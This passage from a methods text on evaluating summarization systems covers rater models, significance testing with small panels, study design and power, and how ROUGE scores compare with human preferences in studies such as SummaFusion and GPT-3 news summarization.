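*μ_c* is how common level *c* is overall, and *π_r* describes rater *r*'s habits. Suppose that good and bad summaries are equally common. Two lenient raters approve 90% of good summaries and 60% of bad ones, while a stricter rater approves 90% of good ones and only 10% of bad ones. If the lenient raters approve a summary and the strict one rejects it, a majority vote passes it. The model gives it only a 20% chance of being good:

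(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.2

The system receives 0.2 of a point for that summary, not a full point. Its score is the average over all its items.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested how much a ranking changed when they dropped some of the raters. Their method, which estimates each rater's habits, helped most on MT-Bench, where people judged answers from six chatbots. About seven people judged each answer. Two raters agreed only 53% of the time, and all of them agreed on 16.6% of answers. Majority voting was just as stable as the method where raters mostly agreed, and slightly more stable on a set of medical summaries with few raters. The researchers acknowledge that estimates of each rater's habits can be unreliable for very small panels. With three raters and fifty documents, the model would have to estimate each person's habits from fifty judgments.

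The assumption that each summary has one true quality level makes sense for factual errors but not for taste, so it is a problem for preference studies. If one rater in three prefers short summaries, the model may treat that person as unreliable and give less weight to a sensible preference. The paper warns that such models could hide genuine minority views.

Other researchers build systems that account for disagreement when choosing an answer. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each candidate answer in a way that penalizes low ratings more than it rewards high ones. At one setting of the formula, an answer that three people rate 3, 3 and 4 beats one that they rate 5, 5 and 1, although the second has the higher average. Few answers have ratings from several people, so the method usually has to estimate the disagreement with a model.

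## What three raters and fifty documents can show

In the SummaFusion study's XSum comparison with PEGASUS, three people cast 150 votes on fifty articles. SummaFusion received 73 votes to PEGASUS's 46. How strong this evidence is depends on whether the sample size is the number of votes, articles or raters.

### Two tests of the same votes

A significance test gives the probability, *p*, of a lead at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if *p* is below 0.05. The counts that Ravaut and colleagues published are enough to run such a test.

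The simplest test treats every vote as independent. Dropping the 31 ties leaves 119 votes. If each were a coin toss, SummaFusion would get 59.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(119 × 0.25), or 5.5. It got 73, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is about 0.02.

The second test treats each rater as one observation. It uses the individual counts recovered from the published averages and standard deviations.

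1. Subtract each rater's votes for PEGASUS from the same rater's votes for SummaFusion. The three leads are 19, −3 and 11.
2. Average them, which gives 9.
3. Calculate their standard deviation, which is 11.1.
4. Divide it by √3 to get the standard error of the average, which is 6.4.
5. Divide the average by its standard error. The result, *t*, is 1.40.

Three raters give two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of observations), so a *t* of 1.40 corresponds to a *p* of about 0.30. The same votes are significant on the first test but far from significant on the second. The table applies both tests to all six comparisons.

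| Dataset | Rival | Votes (SummaFusion–rival) | *p*, every vote separate | Leads of the three raters | *p*, one lead per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | PEGASUS | 73–46 | 0.02 | 19, −3, 11 | 0.30 |
| XSum | SummaReranker | 61–61 | 1.00 | −4, 2, 2 | 1.00 |
| Reddit TIFU | PEGASUS | 92–29 | below 0.001 | 24, 18, 21 | 0.007 |
| Reddit TIFU | SummaReranker | 97–38 | below 0.001 | 18, 23, 18 | 0.007 |
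| SAMSum | PEGASUS | 78–44 | 0.003 | 18, 9, 7 | 0.08 |
| SAMSum | SummaReranker | 73–51 | 0.06 | 9, 6, 7 | 0.01 |

The first test would be correct if 119 different people had each voted on a different article, and would then support a conclusion about readers and articles in general. The second test supports a conclusion about how other readers like these three would judge the same fifty articles. Researchers could also treat the article as the unit, which would show how the same three raters would judge other articles. That test needs the votes on each article, which are unpublished, but the raters' totals limit the possible *p* for XSum. It would be about 0.01 if the raters agreed no more than chance, and at most 0.12 if they agreed as closely as their totals allow.

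Only the Reddit TIFU results are convincing on both tests. They would remain significant even if the threshold were divided by six to account for the six comparisons.

The SAMSum results show that the rater-level test is not only stricter than the first test but can also rank comparisons differently. SummaFusion led PEGASUS by 34 votes and SummaReranker by only 22, yet the smaller lead has the lower *p* in the rater-level test because it was so similar across the three raters. That similarity could be luck, since three raters provide little evidence of how much readers in general differ. A standard deviation of 1.5 in a sample of three is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.8 to 9.6.

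A panel of three also needs a large lead to reach significance. With two degrees of freedom, *t* has to exceed 4.30, compared with about 2 for a large panel. If raters differ as much as they did on XSum, the average lead would have to be 28 documents out of fifty, three times the actual lead. If researchers record only which system each rater favoured, a unanimous panel of three gives a *p* of 0.25, because three raters choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time. A unanimous panel needs at least six raters to get below 0.05.

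### Finding a winner that does not exist

A type I error is finding a significant difference between systems that are equally good. At a threshold of 0.05, a sound test produces this error 5% of the time. Steen and Markert measured how often the usual tests produce it when a few raters judge many summaries.

Steen and Markert used the scores from their own 60 raters to estimate how much raters and documents varied, and then simulated new studies in which all the systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three judgments per summary, but the total number of raters ranged from 3 to 300. They ran 2,000 simulations of each design and analysed them with two common methods, the t-test and a randomization test. The randomization test swaps the systems' labels at random to see how often chance produces a gap as large as the observed one.

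When three raters judged everything, the tests found a significant difference in about 40% of the simulations. With 60 raters, the error rate was still about three percentage points too high. It fell to the correct 5% only when each rater judged a single document and the researchers averaged the three judgments of each document, which would require 300 raters.

The XSum votes show where the extra errors come from. Suppose that readers on the whole have no preference between the two systems, but that individual readers' leads vary as much as the three raters' did, with a standard deviation of 11 documents. The total lead of a three-person panel would then have a standard deviation of about 19 votes. The vote-by-vote test assumes a standard deviation of 11 votes, so it counts any lead of 23 votes or more as significant. About a quarter of panels would have a lead that large. Adding documents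 makes this worse, because the test treats the result as more certain even though it still reflects only three people's tastes.

Few researchers guarded against the problem. Of the 48 evaluations in Steen and Markert's survey that had any statistical analysis, 34 used a t-test or analysis of variance, a related method for several systems, and both methods assume independent judgments. Card, Henderson and colleagues had reached similar conclusions about human ratings shortly before, and more recent work outside summarization confirms them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled large collections of safety and toxicity ratings to see how many ratings it takes to tell a good model from a slightly worse one. On social media comments that raters had judged in batches of twenty, 500 ratings seemed to be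 enough on one measure if the analysis ignored who had given them, but it took 2,500 when the analysis kept each batch's raters together.

### What a mixed-effects model adds

Steen and Markert recommend a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between systems while allowing for differences between raters and between documents. To their knowledge, nobody had used one to evaluate summaries before. Their version, for scores on a seven-point scale, is

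logit P(*Y* ≤ *c*) = *μ_c* − (*system* + *rater* + *document*)

- *Y* is the score that a summary receives and *c* is a point on the scale, so the left side concerns the probability of a score of *c* or lower. The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, which is 0 for a probability of 50%.
- *μ_c* is a threshold for each point on the scale. Because the model estimates every threshold separately, it does not assume that the step from 5 to 6 means as much as the step from 2 to 3.
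- *system* is the advantage of the system that wrote the summary, compared with the reference summaries. This is the fixed effect, the quantity that the researchers want to know.
- *rater* has two parts, one for how generous the person is in general and one for how much the person leans towards this particular system.
- *document* has the same two parts, since some articles are harder to summarize than others, and some suit one system better.

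The last two are random effects. The model treats the raters as a sample from a larger population whose leanings average zero, and estimates how much those leanings vary. The more they vary, the less certain the estimate of the system's advantage is.

Suppose, using invented values, that the threshold for a score of 5 is 0.5 and the system's advantage is 1.0. For an average rater and an average document, the logit is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, so the chance of a score of 5 or lower is 38% and the chance of a 6 or 7 is 62%. For a generous rater (+0.4) who dislikes this system's style (−0.6) and a difficult article (−0.2), the advantage shrinks to 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.6. The logit becomes 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, and the chance of a 6 or 7 falls to 52%.

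The model is simpler for a preference study like SummaFusion's. There are three ordered answers (rival, tie, SummaFusion), so it has two thresholds. It needs no term for a rater's generosity, because each vote compares two summaries, but it still needs one for the rater's leaning towards one system, which the vote-by-vote test leaves out.

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, found in simulations that models that treat ratings as ordered categories detect small differences better than methods that treat them as evenly spaced numbers. The advantage was greatest when ratings varied a lot, as they often do for machine-written text.

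But a mixed-effects model cannot make up for a small panel, because it has to estimate how much readers' leanings vary, and three raters provide only three leanings. The alternative is to average the judgments into independent units and use an ordinary test, as in the rater-level calculation above. Steen and Markert found that this loses no power if there are enough independent units. In their own study, each of the twenty blocks of five articles would be one unit.

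### The same judgments, spread differently

In a crossed design, all the raters judge the same documents, while in a nested design each rater judges a separate set. Researchers usually prefer to collect several judgments per summary, a habit from building datasets, where each item needs a reliable label. Steen and Markert showed that, for comparing systems, a nested design is better than a crossed one with the same number of judgments.

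The reason is easiest to see in the uncertainty of a system's average lead. Let *V_r* be the variance between raters' leanings, *V_d* the variance between documents, and *V_e* the remaining variance of a single vote. With *R* raters and *D* shared documents, the variance of the average lead is

*V_r* / *R* + *V_d* / *D* + *V_e* / (*R* × *D*)

If each of the *R* raters instead gets *D* documents of their own, there are *R* × *D* different documents, and the variance is

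*V_r* / *R* + *V_d* / (*R* × *D*) + *V_e* / (*R* × *D*)

Only the middle term has changed. A second judgment of the same document reduces uncertainty about that document, while a judgment of a new document also reduces uncertainty about documents in general. Neither design reduces the first term, which depends only on the number of raters and is the biggest problem for a panel of three.

Steen and Markert checked this by drawing smaller studies of both kinds from their own data. The nested studies matched the full results at least as well as the others, and usually better. In simulations, the nested design also had more power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, especially when there were few judgments. Power fell sharply when they kept 100 documents and three judgments per summary but used fewer raters in total.

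Pandita and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, collecting more ratings per item. But they were testing how closely a model's output matches people's ratings of each item, which requires a good picture of how people rate that item. In their study, with some measures that reduce each comment to its most common rating, a single rating per comment was enough to reach significance at the lowest budget. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) likewise notes that the best use of a budget depends on the goal, and cites a theoretical result that, with a large enough budget, comparing more items can be better than judging the same ones again.

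### How noisy scores give stable averages

Steen and Markert's raters agreed only weakly on single summaries, yet the systems' average scores correlated closely between two halves of the study. Both results are possible because each half contained about 30 raters and 50 articles, which gave about 150 scores per system. If single scores of equally good summaries have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an average of 150 independent scores has a standard error of 0.12. The systems' average coherence scores ranged from 3.52 to 5.25, so errors of that size would be very unlikely to reverse the order of the best and worst systems.

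They could still change which of two close scores is higher. The reference summaries scored 4.33 for coherence and one system scored 4.17, and the difference was too small for the study to separate them. A correlation over five averages mostly reflects the large gaps. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) defines a measure designed to be stricter. *Stable Ranking Probability* is the probability that a repeated study would preserve the order of every pair of systems that differed significantly the first time.

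*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed comparisons of chatbot answers judged by both crowd workers and screened experts. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Despite these disagreements on individual items, each group's votes ranked the six models in the same order.

Jha warns against reading too much into the identical rankings. Changing the group shifted a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and four of the five gaps between neighbouring models were smaller than three points. Two models 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping places but happened not to. When Jha resampled the items, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the samples. With ten models spread over the same range, that figure would be 86%.

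This does not make a three-rater average equally stable. The halves in Steen and Markert's study shared no raters, so their correlation shows how closely the results match when 30 new people repeat the work. If SummaFusion's fifty articles were split in half, the same three people would have rated both halves, and a high correlation would show only that they had been consistent.

### Are fifty documents enough?

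Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, concluded that fifty documents are enough to compare models. They hired seven professional proofreaders on Upwork and assigned three to CNN/DailyMail, three to Newsroom (another news collection) and one to XSum. Each proofreader read 100 articles and ranked three summaries of each, written by GPT-4 and two smaller models, FlanT5-XXL and StableLM, with no ties allowed. They paid each proofreader $325 for 10 to 13 hours of work, so the study cost about $2,300.

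The raters ranked the summaries in four ways: overall, for someone monitoring the news for important world events, by how well they captured the main details, and by how few unnecessary details they had. They did this from the summaries alone, then marked factual errors on the next page, where the article appeared.

Shaib and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of 25 and of 50 articles from the 100 to find out how many were necessary. They report that the preferred system in each pair was the same in every set of 50 as in the full 100, on all three datasets. With 25 articles, the preference sometimes reversed, but only in the most extreme sets.

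One result is hard to reconcile with this. On CNN/DailyMail, StableLM beat FlanT5 in only 54% of comparisons. Even if the three proofreaders had split two to one on every article, which would make the sets as alike as possible, about 3% of random sets of 50, or around 30 of the 1,000, should have favoured FlanT5. The researchers may have calculated the win rates in some other way, but a lead of 54 to 46 is too small for 50 articles to establish.

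Shaib and colleagues also resampled only the articles. Their analysis shows that these proofreaders would probably have reached the same overall verdicts on other articles, but another panel might have reached different ones. The proofreaders differed on other questions. For factual errors on CNN/DailyMail, Cohen's kappa was 0.52 for one pair of raters, 0.25 for another and 0.13 for the third. The pair with 0.25 agreed best about problems with text quality (0.54), while the pair with 0.52 hardly agreed about them (0.05). With only two of these raters, agreement on either question could have been good or poor, depending on which two were hired.

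The intended use mattered more than the number of articles. On CNN/DailyMail, StableLM beat GPT-4 in 21% of comparisons overall, but in 76% when raters chose the summary that best captured the main details. FlanT5 lost to StableLM overall but won 53% of comparisons when the summary was for a reader monitoring world events. The second reversal is small enough to be chance, but the first is far too large. Adding more articles to the overall comparison would not have revealed it.

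Liu, Fabbri and colleagues reached a much less reassuring conclusion about sample size from their RoSE ratings. They drew samples of different sizes from 500 CNN/DailyMail articles and tested whether each pair of the 12 systems differed significantly in how many of the reference's facts their summaries contained. They then grouped the pairs by the difference in their ROUGE-1 recall, the percentage of the reference's words that also appear in the summary.

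For systems one to two points apart, the power was about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. A study with 100 articles would therefore miss the difference about four times in five. Samples of 50 to 100 articles reached the conventional target of 0.80 only when the systems were more than five points apart. These figures are optimistic for a small panel because the analysis resampled only the articles, not the raters' judgments.

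Shaib and colleagues' clearest results came from comparing GPT-4 with much weaker models, while the systems in RoSE were trained for summarization and mostly similar to one another. The number of votes needed grows quickly as the gap between two systems shrinks. The table gives the number needed for 80% power, assuming that every vote comes from a different reader judging a different article and that ties are dropped.

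| True win rate | Example of an observed win rate this size | Independent votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | GPT-4 over StableLM, CNN/DailyMail | about 20 |
| 76% | SummaFusion over PEGASUS, Reddit TIFU | about 27 |
| 64% | SummaFusion over PEGASUS, SAMSum | about 100 |
| 61% | SummaFusion over PEGASUS, XSum | about 150 |
| 54% | StableLM over FlanT5, CNN/DailyMail | about 1,200 |

Fifty documents are plenty for the first two rows but far too few for the last. Automatic scores suggest that SummaFusion's advantage over PEGASUS differed in size across the three datasets. Its ROUGE-1 lead was 4.41 points on Reddit TIFU, 1.41 on SAMSum and 0.30 on XSum, the same order as the strength of the human results.

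### Which gap separates today's models?

What a small study can show depends on which summaries it compares. When Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues compared five recent models with human writers, the human-written summaries won by margins wide enough for a small study to detect. But no model kept a stable rank across datasets, with either human raters or model judges.

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) compares summaries of headache research written by experts, by Sonnet (one of Anthropic's models) and by GPT-4o. For correctness, the experts' summaries scored 9.14 out of 10, Sonnet's 9.12 and GPT-4o's 8.16. The experts' lead was statistically significant over GPT-4o (*p* = 0.013) but not over Sonnet (*p* = 0.947). On usefulness, the experts led Sonnet by 0.8 points, 8.14 to 7.34, but even that difference narrowly missed significance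 (*p* = 0.057). A larger study might well have confirmed this difference.

Researchers can therefore expect a large gap when they compare a new model with one several generations older, but they should plan for a small gap, closer to those in the lower rows of the table, when choosing between the current leading models.

### Simulating a study before running it

The table above leaves out the differences between raters. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend working out the power of a more realistic design by simulation:

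1. Choose the number of raters and documents, the size of the true difference, and how much raters and documents vary.
2. Have a computer generate an artificial set of ratings from these assumptions.
3. Run the significance test that the real study will use.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The power is the share of runs that find a significant difference in the right direction.

Their simplest example assumes that 65% of people prefer system B. With a sample of 100 people, the preference for B is statistically significant more than 80% of the time, but with a sample of 25, only about 30% of the time. At least 18 of the 25 have to choose B for the result to be significant, so every significant result for B in a sample that small overstates its support, putting it at 72% or more. Small studies that find no significant difference often go unpublished, so readers mostly see the exaggerated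 results.

For ratings on a scale, Card and colleagues have to assume values for seven quantities: the baseline score, the difference between the systems, and five variances. The first four variances are between raters, between raters' leanings towards a system, between documents, and between documents' suitability for a system, and the fifth is whatever variance remains. Published papers rarely report these variances, so Card and colleagues estimated them from several large public datasets with many ratings per text.

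A survey of 117 comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference found that 69% of the experiments had used 100 documents or fewer. The most common design had three raters and 100 documents. With the variances typical of the datasets analyzed, this design had too little power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, or 0.8 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Even with the lowest variances, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 documents required at least ten ratings per document.

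Card and colleagues advise against plugging the observed difference into such a simulation to show that a study was large enough, because a difference that was large by luck would make the study look reliable. It is better to simulate a range of plausible differences beforehand. The notebooks in *NLP power analysis*, the code that accompanies their paper, are a starting point for estimating the variances and running the simulation.

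### Spending 300 judgments

A team that can afford 300 judgments to compare a new summarization system with a baseline could hire three raters to judge the same 100 documents, or thirty raters to judge ten different documents each. To compare the plans, the team can score each vote as +1 for the new system, −1 for the baseline and 0 for a tie. The average score is then the new system's lead.

The example bases its variances on SummaFusion's XSum votes, which are a reasonable guide. The estimated variance between raters' leanings in those votes is about 0.04. The rest of the variance in a single vote is about 0.70, of which the example assigns 0.20 to differences between documents and 0.50 to everything else. The formulas for crossed and nested designs then give the standard error of the lead for four ways of allocating the 300 judgments.

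| Design | Different documents | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, the same 100 documents | 100 | 0.130 |
| 3 raters, 100 documents each | 300 | 0.125 |
| 30 raters, the same 10 documents | 10 | 0.152 |
| 30 raters, 10 documents each | 300 | 0.061 |

Giving three raters separate documents barely reduces the uncertainty, because most of it comes from the raters' own preferences. Having thirty raters judge the same ten documents is the worst design, because ten articles are too few to represent a dataset. Only the last design has both many raters and many documents.

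If the true lead is 0.18, as in the XSum votes, a rater-level t-test would detect it about 15% of the time with three raters on 100 shared documents, and about 82% of the time with thirty raters on ten documents each. If the systems were equally good and the team treated every vote as independent, it would declare a false winner about 45% of the time with three raters, close to what Steen and Markert found in their simulations, and about 11% of the time with thirty. The rater-level test avoids this by averaging each person's scores and testing whether those averages differ from zero.

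Judging takes 15 hours under both plans, at three minutes per judgment. Recruiting and training take a quarter of an hour per rater, which comes to seven and a half hours for thirty raters and 45 minutes for three. The extra time is better spent on more raters than on more documents for the small panel, because even an unlimited number of documents would reduce the three-rater standard error only to 0.115.

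A drawback of the nested plan is that no two raters judge the same document, so the team cannot measure agreement. The team can easily fix this by giving each rater eight documents of their own and two that one other rater also judges. The study then covers 270 documents, 30 of them judged twice, which is enough for a rough estimate of alpha.

Having three raters judge the same documents is still the better choice for some purposes. Testing an automatic score on individual summaries requires several judgments of each one. When checking summaries for factual errors, carefully trained raters may differ so little in their leanings that thirty would be no better than three, and thirty good ones are hard to find.

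Even the better plan, with thirty raters judging ten documents each, is too small to compare two leading models reliably. If the true lead is 0.08, which corresponds to a win rate of 54% when nobody calls a tie, this plan would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 135 raters and 1,350 judgments.

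## Rater preferences compared with ROUGE and other automatic scores

It can take more than a hundred raters to tell two closely matched systems apart. An automatic score costs almost nothing and covers a whole test set, so researchers would like to use one instead of a panel. Whether they can depends on how often the higher-scoring system is also the one raters prefer.

### How ROUGE works

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, or ROUGE, and described four versions of it. Researchers mostly use two of them, ROUGE-N and ROUGE-L.

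ROUGE-N counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. The number of n-grams that the summary shares with the reference gives three figures:

recall = shared n-grams / n-grams in the reference

precision = shared n-grams / n-grams in the summary

F1 = 2 × shared n-grams / (n-grams in the reference + n-grams in the summary)

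Adding words to a summary can raise its ROUGE recall but never lower it, so papers usually report F1, which also takes the summary's length into account. They multiply F1 by 100, so one point is 0.01.

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas but replaces the shared n-grams with the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

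The reference for the Harfield article was "Mill Lane bridge will close from March to September because inspectors found cracked supports." Summary A wrongly gave December as the end of the closure. Summary F is new, and the source supports all of it:

> Summary A: Mill Lane bridge will close from March to December after inspectors found cracks in two supports.
>
> Summary F: Repairs to damaged supports will shut the Mill Lane crossing between March and September.

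Summary A has 16 words and shares 11 of them with the 14-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 11 / (14 + 16), or 73.3 points. Summary F has 14 words and shares seven (*to*, *supports*, *will*, *Mill*, *Lane*, *March* and *September*), so it scores 2 × 7 / (14 + 14), or 50.0.

The gap is wider on the other two versions of ROUGE. Summary A shares eight word pairs with the reference, while Summary F shares only "Mill Lane". All 11 of Summary A's shared words appear in the same order as in the reference, but only four of Summary F's do: *Mill*, *Lane*, *March* and *September*.

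| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with the wrong month | 73.3 | 57.1 | 73.3 |
| F, accurate paraphrase | 50.0 | 7.7 | 28.6 |
| A, with December corrected to September | 80.0 | 64.3 | 80.0 |
| A, with "after" changed to "because" | 80.0 | 64.3 | 80.0 |

The last two rows have the same scores, even though correcting the month would save a driver three months of detours and the other edit only swaps one conjunction for another.

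Real summaries can also have equal ROUGE scores when one of them is wrong. Ravaut and colleagues illustrate SummaFusion with a Reddit post by a man who tried to install a second operating system on his wife's laptop and erased her files. SummaFusion's summary begins "tried to dual boot my wife's macbook pro" and goes on to the loss of four years of data. One of the PEGASUS candidates reports the same loss but begins "i tried to back up my wife's files", which is wrong because he wasn't backing up anything. If we split the texts at spaces, both summaries have a ROUGE-1 of 51 points.

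### SummaFusion's scores and its raters' votes

Flaws like these matter less if they affect both systems equally and average out over thousands of documents. Ravaut and colleagues evaluated the same systems with ROUGE and with raters in the SummaFusion study, so we can check whether this happens. The table shows SummaFusion's lead in ROUGE-1 beside its lead with the average rater, which is counted in documents out of fifty. It has two ROUGE columns because the raters may have seen each rival with either diverse or ordinary beam search.

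| Dataset | Rival | ROUGE-1 lead, rival with diverse search | ROUGE-1 lead, rival with ordinary search | Raters' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | PEGASUS | +0.30 | −0.25 | 9 |
| Reddit TIFU | PEGASUS | +4.41 | +3.80 | 21 |
| SAMSum | PEGASUS | +1.41 | +0.72 | 11 |
| XSum | SummaReranker | +0.04 | −1.04 | 0 |
| Reddit TIFU | SummaReranker | +1.37 | +0.51 | 20 |
| SAMSum | SummaReranker | +0.71 | −0.21 | 7 |

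For each rival, both ROUGE columns and the raters' preferences rank the lead on Reddit TIFU first, SAMSum second and XSum third. Across all six comparisons, ROUGE and the raters' preferences match on which lead is larger in 13 of the 15 possible pairs.

The sizes of the ROUGE and rater leads match less well. SummaFusion's ROUGE-1 lead over PEGASUS is about 15 times larger on Reddit TIFU than on XSum, while its lead with raters is only a little over twice as large. ROUGE-1 leads of 1.37 and 1.41 points corresponded to rater leads of 20 and 11 documents. Readers can't use this table to predict how many raters would prefer a system that gains one ROUGE-1 point.

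The choice of version can change which system has the higher ROUGE-1. If the raters saw the rivals with ordinary search, SummaFusion had the lower ROUGE-1 in three of the six comparisons, yet raters preferred it in two of those and were evenly split in the third. If they saw the versions with diverse search, they never preferred the system with the lower ROUGE-1. The paper doesn't say which versions they saw, so it is unclear whether this study is evidence for ROUGE or partly against it.

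Raters and automatic scores should agree to some extent because of how the systems were trained. SummaFusion learned to reproduce reference summaries and to recognise which candidate has the highest ROUGE, SummaReranker learned to choose candidates by such scores, and PEGASUS learned from the same references. All three therefore write in much the same style, so a system that resembles the references more closely has probably picked better content or made fewer errors.

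The comparison also covers only whole systems. Ravaut and colleagues sorted their test documents by the average ROUGE of the PEGASUS candidates and found that SummaFusion lowered ROUGE in the top fifth, where the candidates were already good. Checking whether raters also preferred PEGASUS on those documents would require the votes on each document, which are unpublished.

### GPT-3 against systems trained on the references

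Rater preferences and automatic scores stopped agreeing in 2022, when researchers began to compare systems trained on reference summaries with a model that had not learned from them. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems. BRIO was the strongest system trained on each dataset's references. T0 had learned many tasks from written instructions, including summarization on some of the standard datasets. The third was a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, which received only the article and a request to summarize it in three sentences (for CNN) or one (for the BBC).

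The researchers collected 100 CNN articles and 100 BBC articles published between March and June 2022, so that GPT-3 could not have seen them in training. They recruited 60 raters on Prolific for each source, Americans for CNN and Britons for the BBC. Each rater judged five articles, with three raters per article. Raters saw all three summaries of an article, picked the best and the worst, and explained both choices in their own words. They could pick more than one summary as best or worst if they saw no real difference.

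Goyal and colleagues asked raters which summary they would like to see while browsing the web. They did not define quality, but they told raters to check the facts and mark down errors. The table shows how often a majority of raters voted each system best or worst. Some rows add up to more than 100 because two systems could both have a majority.

| Source | Vote | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
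| CNN | Best | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| CNN | Worst | 24% | 67% | 9% |
| BBC | Best | 20% | 30% | 57% |
| BBC | Worst | 56% | 29% | 15% |

GPT-3 led the next best system by at least 20 percentage points on both sources, and both leads were statistically significant. Each result came from 60 raters, so one rater's strong preference could not have produced it.

The preference for GPT-3 was much less clear on individual articles. All three raters chose its summary as the best for fewer than 30% of articles. For more than 60%, at least one rater chose the runner-up's summary (BRIO on CNN, T0 on the BBC). Length may also have helped GPT-3, whose BBC summaries averaged 27.7 words, compared with about 20 for the other two systems.

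The raters' comments are more useful than the percentages for understanding why a model lost. BRIO often lost on the BBC articles because its summaries contained misleading or incorrect information. On the CNN articles, raters complained that T0's summaries were short, quoted at length and missed key points.

Goyal and colleagues then scored the same systems with ROUGE on 500 articles from each of four standard datasets. The table shows ROUGE-L.

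| Dataset | BRIO | T0 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 31.4 | 28.5 | 24.7 |
| DailyMail | 39.2 | 34.0 | 28.1 |
| XSum | 41.0 | 35.8 | 20.6 |
| Newsroom | – | 21.4 | 22.2 |

GPT-3 scored 6.7 ROUGE points lower than BRIO on CNN articles and 20.4 points lower on XSum's BBC articles. Earlier research had suggested that people prefer the system with the higher ROUGE score once the gap reaches about five points. Both gaps were larger than that, but raters preferred GPT-3's summaries.

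These ROUGE scores are for summaries of older articles than the ones the raters read, because the 2022 articles were not part of a dataset with reference summaries, so the two tables cover different summaries. The mismatch could explain a reversal this large only if GPT-3 were far worse on older articles, and the researchers noticed no such difference.

### Why the agreement breaks

ROUGE measures both whether a summary has the right content and whether it is written like the reference. When all the systems have learned from the same references, they write in a similar way, so differences in ROUGE mostly reflect content. A system that writes differently also loses points for its style, however good its content is.

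In the BBC study, 61% of the word pairs in BRIO's summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 42% for GPT-3 and 82% for XSum's reference summaries. The figure for GPT-3 was almost the same on CNN articles because GPT-3 had not learned the style of either dataset.

T0's results are the clearest evidence that training on a dataset's reference summaries raises ROUGE. T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on the three datasets it had been trained on, and GPT-3 scored slightly higher on Newsroom, the only one T0 had not been trained on. This training didn't lead the raters in this study to prefer T0's summaries.

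ROUGE and raters can also disagree about models trained on the same data. BRIO and T0 were both trained on XSum, where BRIO led T0 by 5.2 ROUGE points, but raters voted BRIO the worst on 56% of BBC articles and T0 on only 29%. XSum uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the text that systems summarize, so BRIO had only learned to summarize articles without their first sentence. On complete articles, it produced a caption-like fragment around 30% of the time. Goyal and colleagues replaced these fragments with better candidates where they could, but BRIO still lost. The ROUGE test also used articles without their first sentence, so it did not reveal this weakness.

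Goyal and colleagues tested seven automatic scores that don't use a reference, two for overall quality and five for factual consistency, and none ranked the systems in the raters' order on both sources. Most of the factual scores rated GPT-3's CNN summaries low, although the researchers had rarely found errors in them. Some of these scores had been trained with reference summaries as examples of accurate text, so they still favoured the style of those summaries. Others had been tested only on the errors of older systems.

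### Which human judgments ROUGE tracks

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues tested ROUGE against all four kinds of human judgment in their RoSE collection. The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking of the 12 systems by each of three automatic scores and their ranking by each human score.

| Automatic score | No source | With source | Against the reference | Facts matched, with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
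| ROUGE-1 | −0.06 | −0.21 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| BERTScore | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Lite³Pyramid | 0.58 | 0.67 | −0.17 | 0.12 |

BERTScore compares the meanings of words, as a language model represents them, instead of their spelling. Lite³Pyramid automates the matching of small facts.

ROUGE-1 ordered about 92% of system pairs the same way as raters who compared summaries with the reference, but about 39% the same way as raters who had read the article (a tau of −0.21). With only 12 systems, two unrelated rankings could easily produce that tau, so ROUGE probably had no relationship with the second group's scores rather than an inverse one.

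All 12 systems had learned from the same references, so style alone can't explain why ROUGE and the raters disagreed. Length is a likelier explanation. The raters who read the article tended to give higher scores to systems with longer summaries, while F1 penalizes words that the reference lacks. Summaries in the SummaFusion study were much shorter, about one sentence each, which may be why ROUGE and the raters agreed more there.

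Lite³Pyramid has almost the opposite pattern. A researcher could use this table to defend either ROUGE-1 or Lite³Pyramid as a score that "correlates with human judgment." The choice depends on whether the study is about how closely a summary resembles a reference or how well it satisfies someone who has read the source.

ROUGE was also least reliable for closely matched systems, where researchers need it most. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues sorted the 66 pairs of systems by how far apart they were on matched facts and divided them into six groups of 11. In the closest group, ROUGE-1 picked the same winner as the raters in 6 of the 11 pairs, about what chance would produce. They agreed on 9 pairs in the next group and on all 11 in each of the other four. A panel of three raters has the same weakness, so ROUGE can't settle a comparison between systems that are too close for the raters to separate.

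### Early model judges

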